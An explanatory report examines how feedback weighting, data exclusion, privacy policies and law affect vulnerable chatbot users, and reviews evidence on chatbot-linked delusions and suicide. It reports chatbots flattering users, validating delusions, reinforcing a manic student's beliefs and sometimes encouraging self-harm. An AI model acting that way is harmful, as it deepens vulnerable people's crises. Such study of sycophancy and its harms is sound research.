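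Under per-user weighting, a person with such a history counts as much as someone who once asked for a recipe. Whether this is good depends on what the person would tell the company. In the middle of a delusion, they would probably reward answers that confirm it, and per-user weighting limits the damage. Afterwards, they may understand better than anyone what went wrong. Suppose the ten heavy raters have been through this and now choose flattery only 10% of the time, while the other 990 users, who have had no such problem, choose it 70% of the time. Flattery then gets 27% of the vote if the company counts ratings, but 69% if it counts people. Per-user weighting reduces the influence of heavy raters even when they have learned from experience that flattery is harmful.

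Weighting feedback only by volume cannot separate these cases. It also reduces the influence of many people who are probably neither deluded nor recovering, since heavier users of Copilot turned to it more often for complex and professional tasks. Applying a separate cap to each kind of conversation could partly fix this, because a person's thousand coding questions would not use up the weight of their ten conversations about despair.

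### How pooling outvotes minorities

Even with one rating per person, a small group can lose every vote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, show that a standard reward model, fitted without constraints, predicts that everyone will prefer a response with a probability equal to the share of ratings that chose it. If one group holds a share $q$ of the ratings, the model's prediction is

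$$p=q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' own rates of choosing the response. The model misses the second group's rate by $q$ times the difference between the groups, so the bigger the first group, the worse the model represents the second. Moving from per-rating to per-user weights turns the ten heavy raters from a 72% majority into a 1% minority. The model's error about them grows from 28% of the difference between them and everyone else to 99% of it.

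Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice and that the reward model does not know, such as their income, their state of mind or the instructions they were following. When there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. For a response $a$ in a set $A$ of possible responses, this is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

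where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. With only two responses, this amounts to a majority vote. With more, it also reflects how far down the list people put a response, which gives minorities some protection.

Suppose the majority of raters rank a flattering answer first and a frank one second, while a minority rank the frank answer first and the flattering one last. With $K$ possible responses, the frank answer has the higher Borda count if the minority is more than $1/K$ of the raters. A minority of 35% would therefore win with three responses, although it would lose a straight vote. A minority of 1% would need more than a hundred responses to win.

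No choice of weights can fix this completely. In the college admissions example, every student already had one vote, and the Pell Grant still lost. The Borda count uses how a person ranks a response among the alternatives instead of how much they benefit from it, so it doesn't account for the size of a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

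The same paper proposes distributional preference learning, which makes the disagreement visible by giving each response a range of scores instead of one. A cautious developer can then train on the low end of the range. The paper tests this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the new method when it scored each response near the bottom of its range. The new method was also almost as good as the standard model at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary questions. But the two kinds of raters contributed about equally to that dataset. If only 1 rater in 1,000 objected to an answer, even the lowest 1% of its range would probably not reflect the objection.

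Another option is to model each person separately and combine the models afterwards. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn features that all users share, then fit a short list of weights for how much each user cares about each feature. Sharing the features makes this possible even for people who give few ratings. The developer then has to choose a rule for combining the individual reward models, a choice that is implicit in ordinary training and easy to miss.

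People can game any such rule. Under the Borda count, a rater can gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival of their favorite last. Park and colleagues design a system of costs that makes honesty each rater's best strategy. It might work with paid annotators, but a company probably couldn't charge the public for giving a thumbs up or down.

### People who never rate

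Reweighting can change the influence only of people who gave a rating. If an assistant harms 20 of its 1,000 users, and 5% of those 20 rate it compared with 30% of the others, the company can expect about 295 raters, only one of whom was harmed. Harmed users make up 2% of all users but only 0.3% of raters, and per-user weighting does not change that share.

Survey statisticians correct for this by weighting each answer by one over the probability of getting it. The one harmed rater would then count for 20 people and each of the others for about 3.3, which restores the right proportions on average. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 harmed users responds. The company would also need to know how likely harmed users are to respond, which requires some information about those who don't. If the worst affected users never respond, weighting cannot account for them.

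Some users also give no feedback for ordinary reasons. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback buttons, the most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know the option existed. Those who had written comments rarely did so out of social or ethical concern, the least common motive on the list. Users also could not change a rating once they had sent it, so someone who gave a thumbs up during a manic episode could not take it back a month later.

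Careful research has the same difficulty. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for their 28-day trial, and 981 completed it. They also invited ChatGPT users to take a short survey, and warn that those who responded may differ from those who did not. The invitation appeared only on the website, although the voice mode they were studying was at first available only on phones.

Feedback data can also lose the people an assistant serves badly. If they give up on it, the next round of data contains fewer of them, and the next version may serve them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues analyzed this feedback loop in 2018.

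### Recruiting the missing people

If the people who matter most do not submit ratings, a company can seek them out. Moore and colleagues found their 19 participants through a survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists. Relatives could also share conversations, which is the only way to learn from someone who has died. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Such a sample is also biased, toward people who have realized, or whose families have realized, that something went wrong. Someone who is still delusional is unlikely to answer an advertisement about harm from chatbots.

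A larger recruited sample would make measurement much more precise. With 500 people who have a history of psychosis, the standard error of a percentage would be about 2 points, compared with 10 points for the 23 prompts that a cross-section of users might supply. But to get a correct average, the company would have to weight these people by their share of all users, which is 7 in 10,000. Even a perfectly representative sample therefore does not protect a very small group if the goal is still an average of votes. The company would have to give the group more weight than its share of users, or use the recruited sample to check whether the assistant meets a welfare floor.

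Clinicians are the other obvious addition, since they can recognize a dangerous answer that the user enjoyed. Suppose that, in conversations with signs of delusion, users choose the answer that agrees with the delusion 60% of the time and clinicians choose it 5% of the time. Clinicians would need just over 18% of the total weight for the other answer to win. Alongside 1,000 equally weighted users, a panel of perhaps a dozen clinicians would need the combined weight of about 220 users. That much weight is easy to defend in conversations about delusions but not in those about politics or religion, so somebody has to decide which conversations it applies to.

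Clinicians also disagree with one another, as the professionals who graded advice for Luettgau and colleagues did, and they usually see a transcript without knowing what happened to the person afterwards. People who have recovered know what happened to them, so a company could ask them, with their consent and at a time when they are well, to reread their old conversations and mark the replies that made things worse.

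## The case for leaving vulnerable users' conversations out of training

The fifth view is that conversations with vulnerable users should not shape the assistant at all. A company that cannot decide how much a deluded person's thumbs-up should count could simply ignore it. People hold this view for two reasons, which lead to different rules. Some think these users never really agreed to supply training data, and others think an assistant that learns from their approval may learn to harm them.

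### Consent and approval

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die is looking for help and isn't deciding whether to contribute training data, but the company can often train its next model on the conversation anyway. Most people never change a default setting, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025), which reviewed 28 policy documents from six large US developers, found that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default.

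Chats are also unusually revealing. A form might record that a person has HIV, but a conversation might also reveal that they caught it by injecting drugs. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user. Models can also memorize personal data and repeat it to other users.

Consent given during a crisis is hard to take back. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, the company normally removes a deleted conversation within 30 days, unless it has already removed the user's identity and separated the conversation from the account. Deleting a conversation also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. King and colleagues note that children cannot legally consent at all.

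The safety argument applies even when users fully consent. A man in a manic episode may gladly share his chats and give a thumbs-up to every reply that calls his business plan brilliant, but learning from him would still be dangerous. By contrast, a woman may press thumbs-down because the assistant brushed off her talk of suicide. Her feedback is accurate and could protect the next person, but under the privacy argument it still can't be used without her consent.

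### Four treatments

"Exclusion" can mean dropping the whole conversation, dropping only the user's rating, having experts relabel the text, or using the conversation only for testing.

Leaving the whole conversation out of training protects privacy most, particularly if the company also deletes its copy. Leaving out only the user's rating protects it much less, because the text can still shape the assistant. Nie and colleagues describe how this works for Meta's character chatbots. For each prompt taken from real conversations, a model generates several replies and a reward model scores them. The best reply is added to the training set if its score is high enough. This process does not use the user's own opinion of the original reply, but judges replies to that user with a reward model trained on other people's preferences.

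Companies can also treat a user's behavior as a rating when the user never meant it as one. Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting within ten minutes, and used both predictions to help select training examples. If a company deleted the thumbs-ups from crisis conversations but kept counting whether users carried on chatting, it would still be rewarding the assistant for holding their attention.

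Relabeling replaces the user's judgment with an expert's, which is slow. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so by OpenAI's estimate of 15 in 10,000, about a million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. Experts could label only a small sample of their conversations. A small sample may be enough, since the comparisons behind InstructGPT covered only 33,000 prompts, and it limits how many people have a stranger read what they wrote in a crisis. For those in the sample, though, relabeling is the most intrusive of the four treatments.

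The model cannot memorize a conversation kept only for testing, but the company still has to store it and someone may have to read it. The conversation also slightly influences the assistant if the company uses the test to choose between versions. Picking the best of 16 versions passes on at most $\log_2 16=4$ bits, far too little to reproduce anyone's conversation. The test can show that the assistant handles delusions badly, but the company has to use something else to train it to do better.

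The treatments would have different effects in the example of the coded messages from neighbors. In that example, 2% of users were deluded, and 90% of them preferred a reply that agreed, compared with 20% of the other users. If experts relabeled the deluded users' conversations and chose agreement 5% of the time, a reward model would learn the following preferences for agreement.

| Deluded users' conversations | Model cannot recognize these users | Model can recognize them |
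|---|---|---|
| Kept with their ratings | 21.4% | 90% |
| Dropped, kept without ratings, or used only for testing | 20% | No direct evidence |
| Relabeled by experts | 19.7% | 5% |

The treatment hardly matters in the first column, because 2% of the data barely changes an average. Once the model can recognize a deluded user, dropping the ratings stops it from learning what that user likes to hear but does not teach it anything else instead.

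### How a filter works

A company has to find the conversations before it can apply any of these treatments. It usually uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely each conversation is to involve, say, a suicidal crisis. The company then picks a threshold and filters out every conversation that scores above it.

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer crises but flag more ordinary conversations by mistake. If 1,000 of a million conversations involve someone in crisis, a classifier with a low threshold might catch 95% of the crises but also flag 5% of ordinary conversations. With a high threshold, it might catch 60% of the crises and flag 0.1% of ordinary ones.

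| Per million conversations | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis conversations removed | 950 | 600 |
| Crisis conversations missed | 50 | 400 |
| Ordinary conversations removed | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 98% | 62% |

Losing 5% of the ordinary data would do little harm if the false alarms were spread evenly across topics, but most would probably be conversations about grief, illness or low mood, or ones in which novelists and nursing students asked about suicide for their work. If the million conversations included 60,000 of these and nearly all the false alarms fell among them, the low threshold would remove about five sixths of them, leaving the assistant few examples of how to comfort someone whose dog has died.

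Filtering mostly misses vulnerable users who never mention suicide or who express a delusion in calm, plausible language, so the missed users are not a random sample. Their ratings stay in the data and look like everyone else's.

The company also has to decide how much to remove. A delusion may become obvious only at the thirtieth message, after the user has approved of twenty replies that encouraged it, so removing individual messages would leave many of those replies in the training data. Removing everything from the user's account is more thorough, but the company must then keep a record that a particular person may be psychotic. That record is sensitive health information, so keeping it conflicts with the aim of protecting the person's privacy.

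Filtering personal data out of chats does not remove misleading feedback. Taking a name out of a conversation about suicide makes it harder to trace, but the user's misleading thumbs-up stays in the training data. King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Anthropic also reported in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

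The safety and privacy filter that Nie and colleagues describe is closer to what proponents of the fifth view want, because it removes conversations before annotators see them or a model trains on them. This would include conversations about suicide if the filter's classifiers flag them. The team also adds safety examples produced inside the company, so the model does not have to learn about safety from its users.

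### What the companies do

The published policies mostly sort chats by the user's age, type of account and settings. The table gives the main rules for consumer products. Its sources are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026) and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* (October 2026), Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026). For Meta, Microsoft and Google's teenage users, the source is the review by King and colleagues, who read the policies in May 2025.

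| Company | Adults' chats | Minors' chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user opts out | On by default for teen accounts linked to a parent, who can turn it off |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | Does not accept users under 18 |
| Google | Trains on them while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Trains on 13- to 18-year-olds' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta | May train on them, with no clear way to opt out | Accepts users from 13 and probably trains on their chats |
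| Microsoft | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Does not train on chats of signed-in users under 18 |

Anthropic's rule is the hardest to classify. Until 2025 it trained on chats only if users had opted in. That year it asked all users to choose whether to allow training, and existing users had to answer by October 8 to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues count it as a switch to training by default. Anthropic keeps data for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. It doesn't verify users' ages when they open an account, so teenagers can get past its age limit by lying about their age.

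Google announced in 2025 that it would not train on the data of under-13s who use Gemini through a parent's account, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link*. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, took the more drastic step of barring under-18s from open-ended chats. The ban prevents training on these chats by preventing the chats themselves, but teenagers also lose whatever good the chats did them.

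Business customers get more protection than any of these groups. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found this is typical. A therapist who discusses a patient through a clinic's business account therefore has stronger protection by default than the patient who talks to ChatGPT at home.

Most of these settings also have an exception for feedback. If an OpenAI user has opted out of training but rates a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user gives Anthropic feedback, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. When a Google user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to develop its models. A rating means little without its context, but this exception is the reverse of what the safety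 argument recommends. If a deluded user who has opted out gives a reply a positive rating, both the conversation and the rating may enter the training data.

Another of Anthropic's exceptions works more like relabeling. When Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review, it may use the text to train the models that detect violations of its rules, even if the user has not allowed training. A detector can learn from the conversation without learning to please the user. This addresses the safety argument but sacrifices privacy, because the user still hasn't agreed to the training.

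### What the law requires

The main US federal rule on children's data protects only those under 13. Services that are aimed at children, or that know a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to disclose it to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has stated that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. A company that trains its own model on chats it collected lawfully does not need this separate consent, which is required only for disclosure.

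New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, also covers teenagers. It requires companies to get informed consent from users aged 13 to 17 before processing their data beyond what is strictly necessary for a list of permitted purposes. The list includes internal business operations but explicitly excludes research and development, so training a general model on teenagers' chats seems to require consent. Other states protect health data for users of any age. In its *Health Privacy Notice* of November 2026, OpenAI accepts that data shared with ChatGPT's health feature may be "Consumer Health Data" under Washington and Nevada law. State laws written for chatbots mostly impose safety duties instead.

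King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies that had trained AI on personal information delete both the data and the resulting algorithms. One of the companies, the former Weight Watchers, had illegally collected children's health data. As of 2025, the FTC had not imposed this penalty on a large developer of language models.

European law is stricter, at least as written. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. For training on chats, OpenAI and Google both rely on "legitimate interests", which means that the company's reasons must outweigh the rights of the people concerned, with particular care for children. Google asks for consent only for some kinds of data, such as voice recordings. But the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate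 interests is not one of the exceptions. A user who discusses their own psychosis clearly reveals information about their health, but how the prohibition applies to a training set that includes such conversations among millions of unrelated ones is less settled.

Where the law requires consent, getting it addresses only the privacy argument. A parent's consent can make it lawful to train a model on a 12-year-old's thumbs-up, but the rating is still no better a guide to what is good for the child.

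### The unprepared assistant

The main objection to exclusion is that vulnerable people go on using the assistant after their conversations have left the training data. Write $C$ for the set of crisis conversations and $\varepsilon$ for their share of actual use. The assistant's average performance in the world is

$$J=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x\notin C]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x\in C]$$

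Training without crisis conversations directly improves only average wellbeing. The risk of severe harm to vulnerable users still depends on habits the assistant learned from everyone else. For example, a user might write that they have quit their pills and never felt so alive. People who announce that they have quit smoking or left a bad job usually want congratulations, and an assistant that has learned from them may congratulate someone who is becoming manic.

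Meta's experience gives this objection some support. Nie and colleagues report that training on prompts from conversations with a recent version of the model was important, which suggests that practice on realistic situations matters. But they were trying to make characters more engaging, not safer. Companies also make this argument. Anthropic told its users that sharing chats would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

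When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised that conversations there would not train its foundation models. Under the November notice, the promise covers only the records that users sync from doctors and health apps. OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings, and says this will make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". That argument and the company's commercial interest both favor collecting more data, so outsiders can't easily tell which led to the change.

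How much the objection matters depends on what the assistant learns from everyone else. Frankness may carry over to people in crisis if most users reward it, and then dropping vulnerable users' conversations would do little harm. But if most users reward flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter even without those conversations, so excluding them won't protect anyone. Experiments that filtered harmful conversations out of the training data are also relevant.

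Expert relabeling is the only one of the four treatments that fully avoids the objection, because the assistant practices on real crises and learns what a good reply would have been. Dropping the conversation leaves the assistant unprepared. Keeping the text without the rating lets it practice, but the reward model may have learned to reward congratulating people who quit things, so the practice could strengthen the wrong habit. Testing reveals the problem, and the company can then refuse to launch, but using the test conversations to fix the problem would turn them into training data.

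A defender of privacy can accept that an assistant may need examples of crises and still object that a company has no right to any particular person's crisis. Clinicians can write examples or play the part of a patient, and people who have recovered can donate their old conversations. King and colleagues recommend that companies train only on the chats of users who have opted in, which would probably leave plenty of data. If only 1 in 100 of the million or so people a week who show signs of suicidal intent agreed to share a conversation, a company would have about 10,000 conversations a week, probably more than its experts could label.

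The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Someone with paranoid delusions is unlikely to opt in, and invented examples may miss what such a person would actually write. Differential privacy, a technical measure that King and colleagues mention, might make some of the reluctant more willing. It adds enough noise to training that including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, where a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one person can raise a probability by at most about 11%, but 23 people together could raise it by a factor of up to 10. The model can therefore learn a pattern that many people share while keeping almost no trace of any one of them. But the noise hides more of a pattern when fewer people share it, so differential privacy is least useful for the small groups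 that the assistant most needs to learn about.

The consent that the privacy argument requires is also hard to time, because the company has to wait until people are well enough to decide, which could be weeks after the conversation. Until then it has to keep a record of the crisis, and its request may reach someone who has been trying to forget it.

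## How many users are severely harmed, and does the assistant cause it?

The more people assistants hurt, the more urgently developers need any of the five remedies. Public debate often confuses three numbers: how many users show signs of a crisis, how many of those users get a bad answer, and how many are worse off than they would have been without the assistant. If a man tells an assistant that he wants to die and it persuades him to call his sister, he counts only toward the first number.

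An assistant may also do harm even when it gives the recommended advice. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but her therapist, parents and best friend did not know how ill she was, and her mother believes the chatbot kept her from telling them.

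### Signs of crisis

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025. The last column applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

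The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

The shares may well have changed. ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since the estimate, and the new users may be more or less troubled than earlier ones. The assistant has changed too, which affects what people tell it. OpenAI warned that its figures might shift as it refined its definitions, and that later measurements might not be comparable. It does not seem to have published newer shares. In August 2026, NPR still applied the old 0.15% to 900 million users to estimate that 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent.

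The estimates also include some false alarms. Suppose 0.10% of users are suicidal, and a detector flags 80% of them and 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of those will not be suicidal. The yearly share is also hard to infer from a weekly one. It would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

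### Bad answers

Nobody knows, even roughly, how many people in crisis get a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% for conversations about suicide or psychosis, and by about 80% for those showing emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before or after the update. If 10% of replies to suicidal users were unsatisfactory before the update, 3.5% would be afterward. That would be 63,000 people a week if each of the 1.8 million got one reply. If the rate before the update was 1%, it would be 6,300 people a week.

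"Unsatisfactory" also covers a wide range of replies, because OpenAI counts any that do not fully meet its guidelines. The problem could be anything from a clumsy phrase to encouragement to die. Clinicians who judged whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Moore and colleagues studied some of the worst cases by collecting chat logs from 19 people with delusions. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. The researchers were looking for people who had come to harm, so these rates would be far too high for ordinary users.

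### What affected people report

No company publishes a count of the people its assistant has made worse. The largest academic collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that gathered accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these accounts, 95 written by the affected people themselves and the rest by relatives, partners, friends and others.

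Clinicians coded what each of the 185 accounts described. They found delusions in 102, most often grandiose, and a common theme was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 3 of the 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs. Isolation appeared in 105 accounts, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

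These accounts show that the harm people attribute to chatbots can be very severe, but they can't show how common it is, because only people who believed a chatbot had done harm had a reason to fill in the form. Nobody verified the accounts. The clinicians often found it hard to tell from a short description even whether a delusion was present, and agreement between them was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts but only 31% of first-hand ones, perhaps because people in a delusion don't notice how isolated they are, or because relatives write in only about the most serious cases.

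Chat logs don't depend on users' memories. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, an AI model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking. It labeled 37.5% of the chatbot's messages as telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

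However, the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of contented heavy users, whom a chatbot might flatter just as often. Conversations ran longer after romantic messages, perhaps because romance keeps people talking, or perhaps because people who were already more absorbed were more likely to turn to romance.

### What hospitals record

Unlike the reports and chat logs, hospital records cover a known number of people, so they can be used to calculate how often possible harm was recorded. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched Danish psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots. The records covered about 54,000 patients, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers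 read the notes and judged that 38 patients had possibly been harmed. The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. That is possible harm in about 7 of every 10,000 patients, and worsened delusions in about 2.

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of these cases, and the delusion was about the chatbot in another 21%, so chatbot use could have triggered new symptoms in at most four patients. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no sign of having used a chatbot, which shows how easily a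 new technology can become the subject of a delusion without being used.

Both studies probably missed many cases. A keyword search finds only what a clinician wrote down, and few clinicians routinely asked about chatbots in those years. People who never sought treatment don't appear in the records. But a note that mentions a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot did harm, so some of the cases the researchers found may be mistaken. The rates also describe psychiatric patients and can't be applied to all ChatGPT users.

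Some psychiatrists have seen very little of this. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, expected a wave of patients that never came. But the clinicians at Vanderbilt began their study because they had noticed a rise. Both impressions are compatible with a modest effect. If a clinic sees 200 new patients with psychosis a year, that number typically varies by about 14 by chance. If assistants made new cases 10% more common, the clinic would see 20 more patients, which is hard to tell from an ordinary busy year. Torous's experience is evidence against a doubling, but not against an increase of a few percent.

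### The four-week trial

A trial can follow people from before any harm occurs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to use it through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

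On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the assistant had worse results. They ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it, less social, and with higher scores for problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. These associations were also small. The largest, for dependence, had a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale. Voice users did better than text users at average levels of use, but the advantage disappeared among those who talked longest. An average over all participants would therefore have hidden the heavier users' worse results.

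Participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use could be a result of these problems as well as a cause. The comparison of text with voice is not purely experimental either, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the random assignment had affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text.

The trial provides almost no evidence about severe harm. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while "intensive use" in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied meant most waking hours, or repeated sessions of at least eight hours. If the 981 participants had been typical ChatGPT users, there would have been an even chance that none showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

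### A student with no history of illness

In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard describe the unusually well-documented case of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development and to discuss deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians.

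As his behavior became more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. They gave him benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, against his will. The mania and delusions gradually faded after he went home. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often begins in early adulthood, and someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to share them. A chatbot is available all night, so the intense use could have been an early symptom of the illness. ChatGPT could also have made a mild episode severe, which would be a serious harm even if the episode was going to begin anyway.

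### Which came first

Nearly all the evidence doesn't establish whether assistants cause the harm, because people often turn to chatbots when they already feel unwell. Surveys cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that between 24% and 49% of users had used a chatbot for their mental health. Even if assistants had no effect, their users would include many people in distress, and some of them would get worse.

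Psychotic illness begins in very roughly 25 of every 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 300,000 of 1.2 billion users would have a first episode each year even if assistants had no effect, and some would have been talking to one when it began. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots. Coincidence alone could produce that many cases, but so could a real effect. If assistants increased the rate of first episodes by 1%, 3,000 more people would have one each year.

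Individual cases often have several possible causes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her "You're not crazy," according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. But she had also been going without sleep, which can itself bring on psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors concluded that the chatbot had contributed to the patient's decline but was not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that talking to a chatbot causes or worsens psychosis.

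### Timing and first episodes

People who think assistants cause harm point to when the cases occurred. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 came for treatment after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The period after the release makes up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put only 16 patients there. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

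Both patterns have other explanations. Chatbot use grew enormously over these years, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it after the first news stories. The Human Line Project's form opened in August 2025, and people tend to report what has just happened to them, so we would expect reported cases to cluster in the months before, even if the harm had been spread evenly over several years.

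They also point to people who had never been ill. Morrin and colleagues' raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of the accounts, and 61% of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI but had not used a chatbot. But everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, so the lack of a history does not show that something new caused the illness. The history is also uncertain in many of the accounts because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among the people who wrote about themselves, 55% had an earlier diagnosis.

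Julia Sheffield, who worked on the Vanderbilt study, suggests that chatbots can do the most damage in the first stage of psychosis, when people notice strange things happening to them and badly want an explanation but have not yet settled on one. On this account, the illness comes first and the chatbot makes it worse, which fits the finding that chatbots mostly amplified existing symptoms.

### How a rational user could spiral

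Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could lead someone who reasons perfectly to become certain of something false. In one example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round, the user voices an opinion at random, with odds that match their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood, and reports one of them.

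The user assumes that the chatbot picked the evidence at random and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. After a report that points to the falsehood,

$$\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}\;\text{becomes}\;\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

so the odds of the false belief grow by half. A report that points to the truth reduces them by the same factor. Starting from even odds, a user who has heard 12 more misleading reports than correct ones has odds of $1.5^{12}\approx130$ to 1 and is more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

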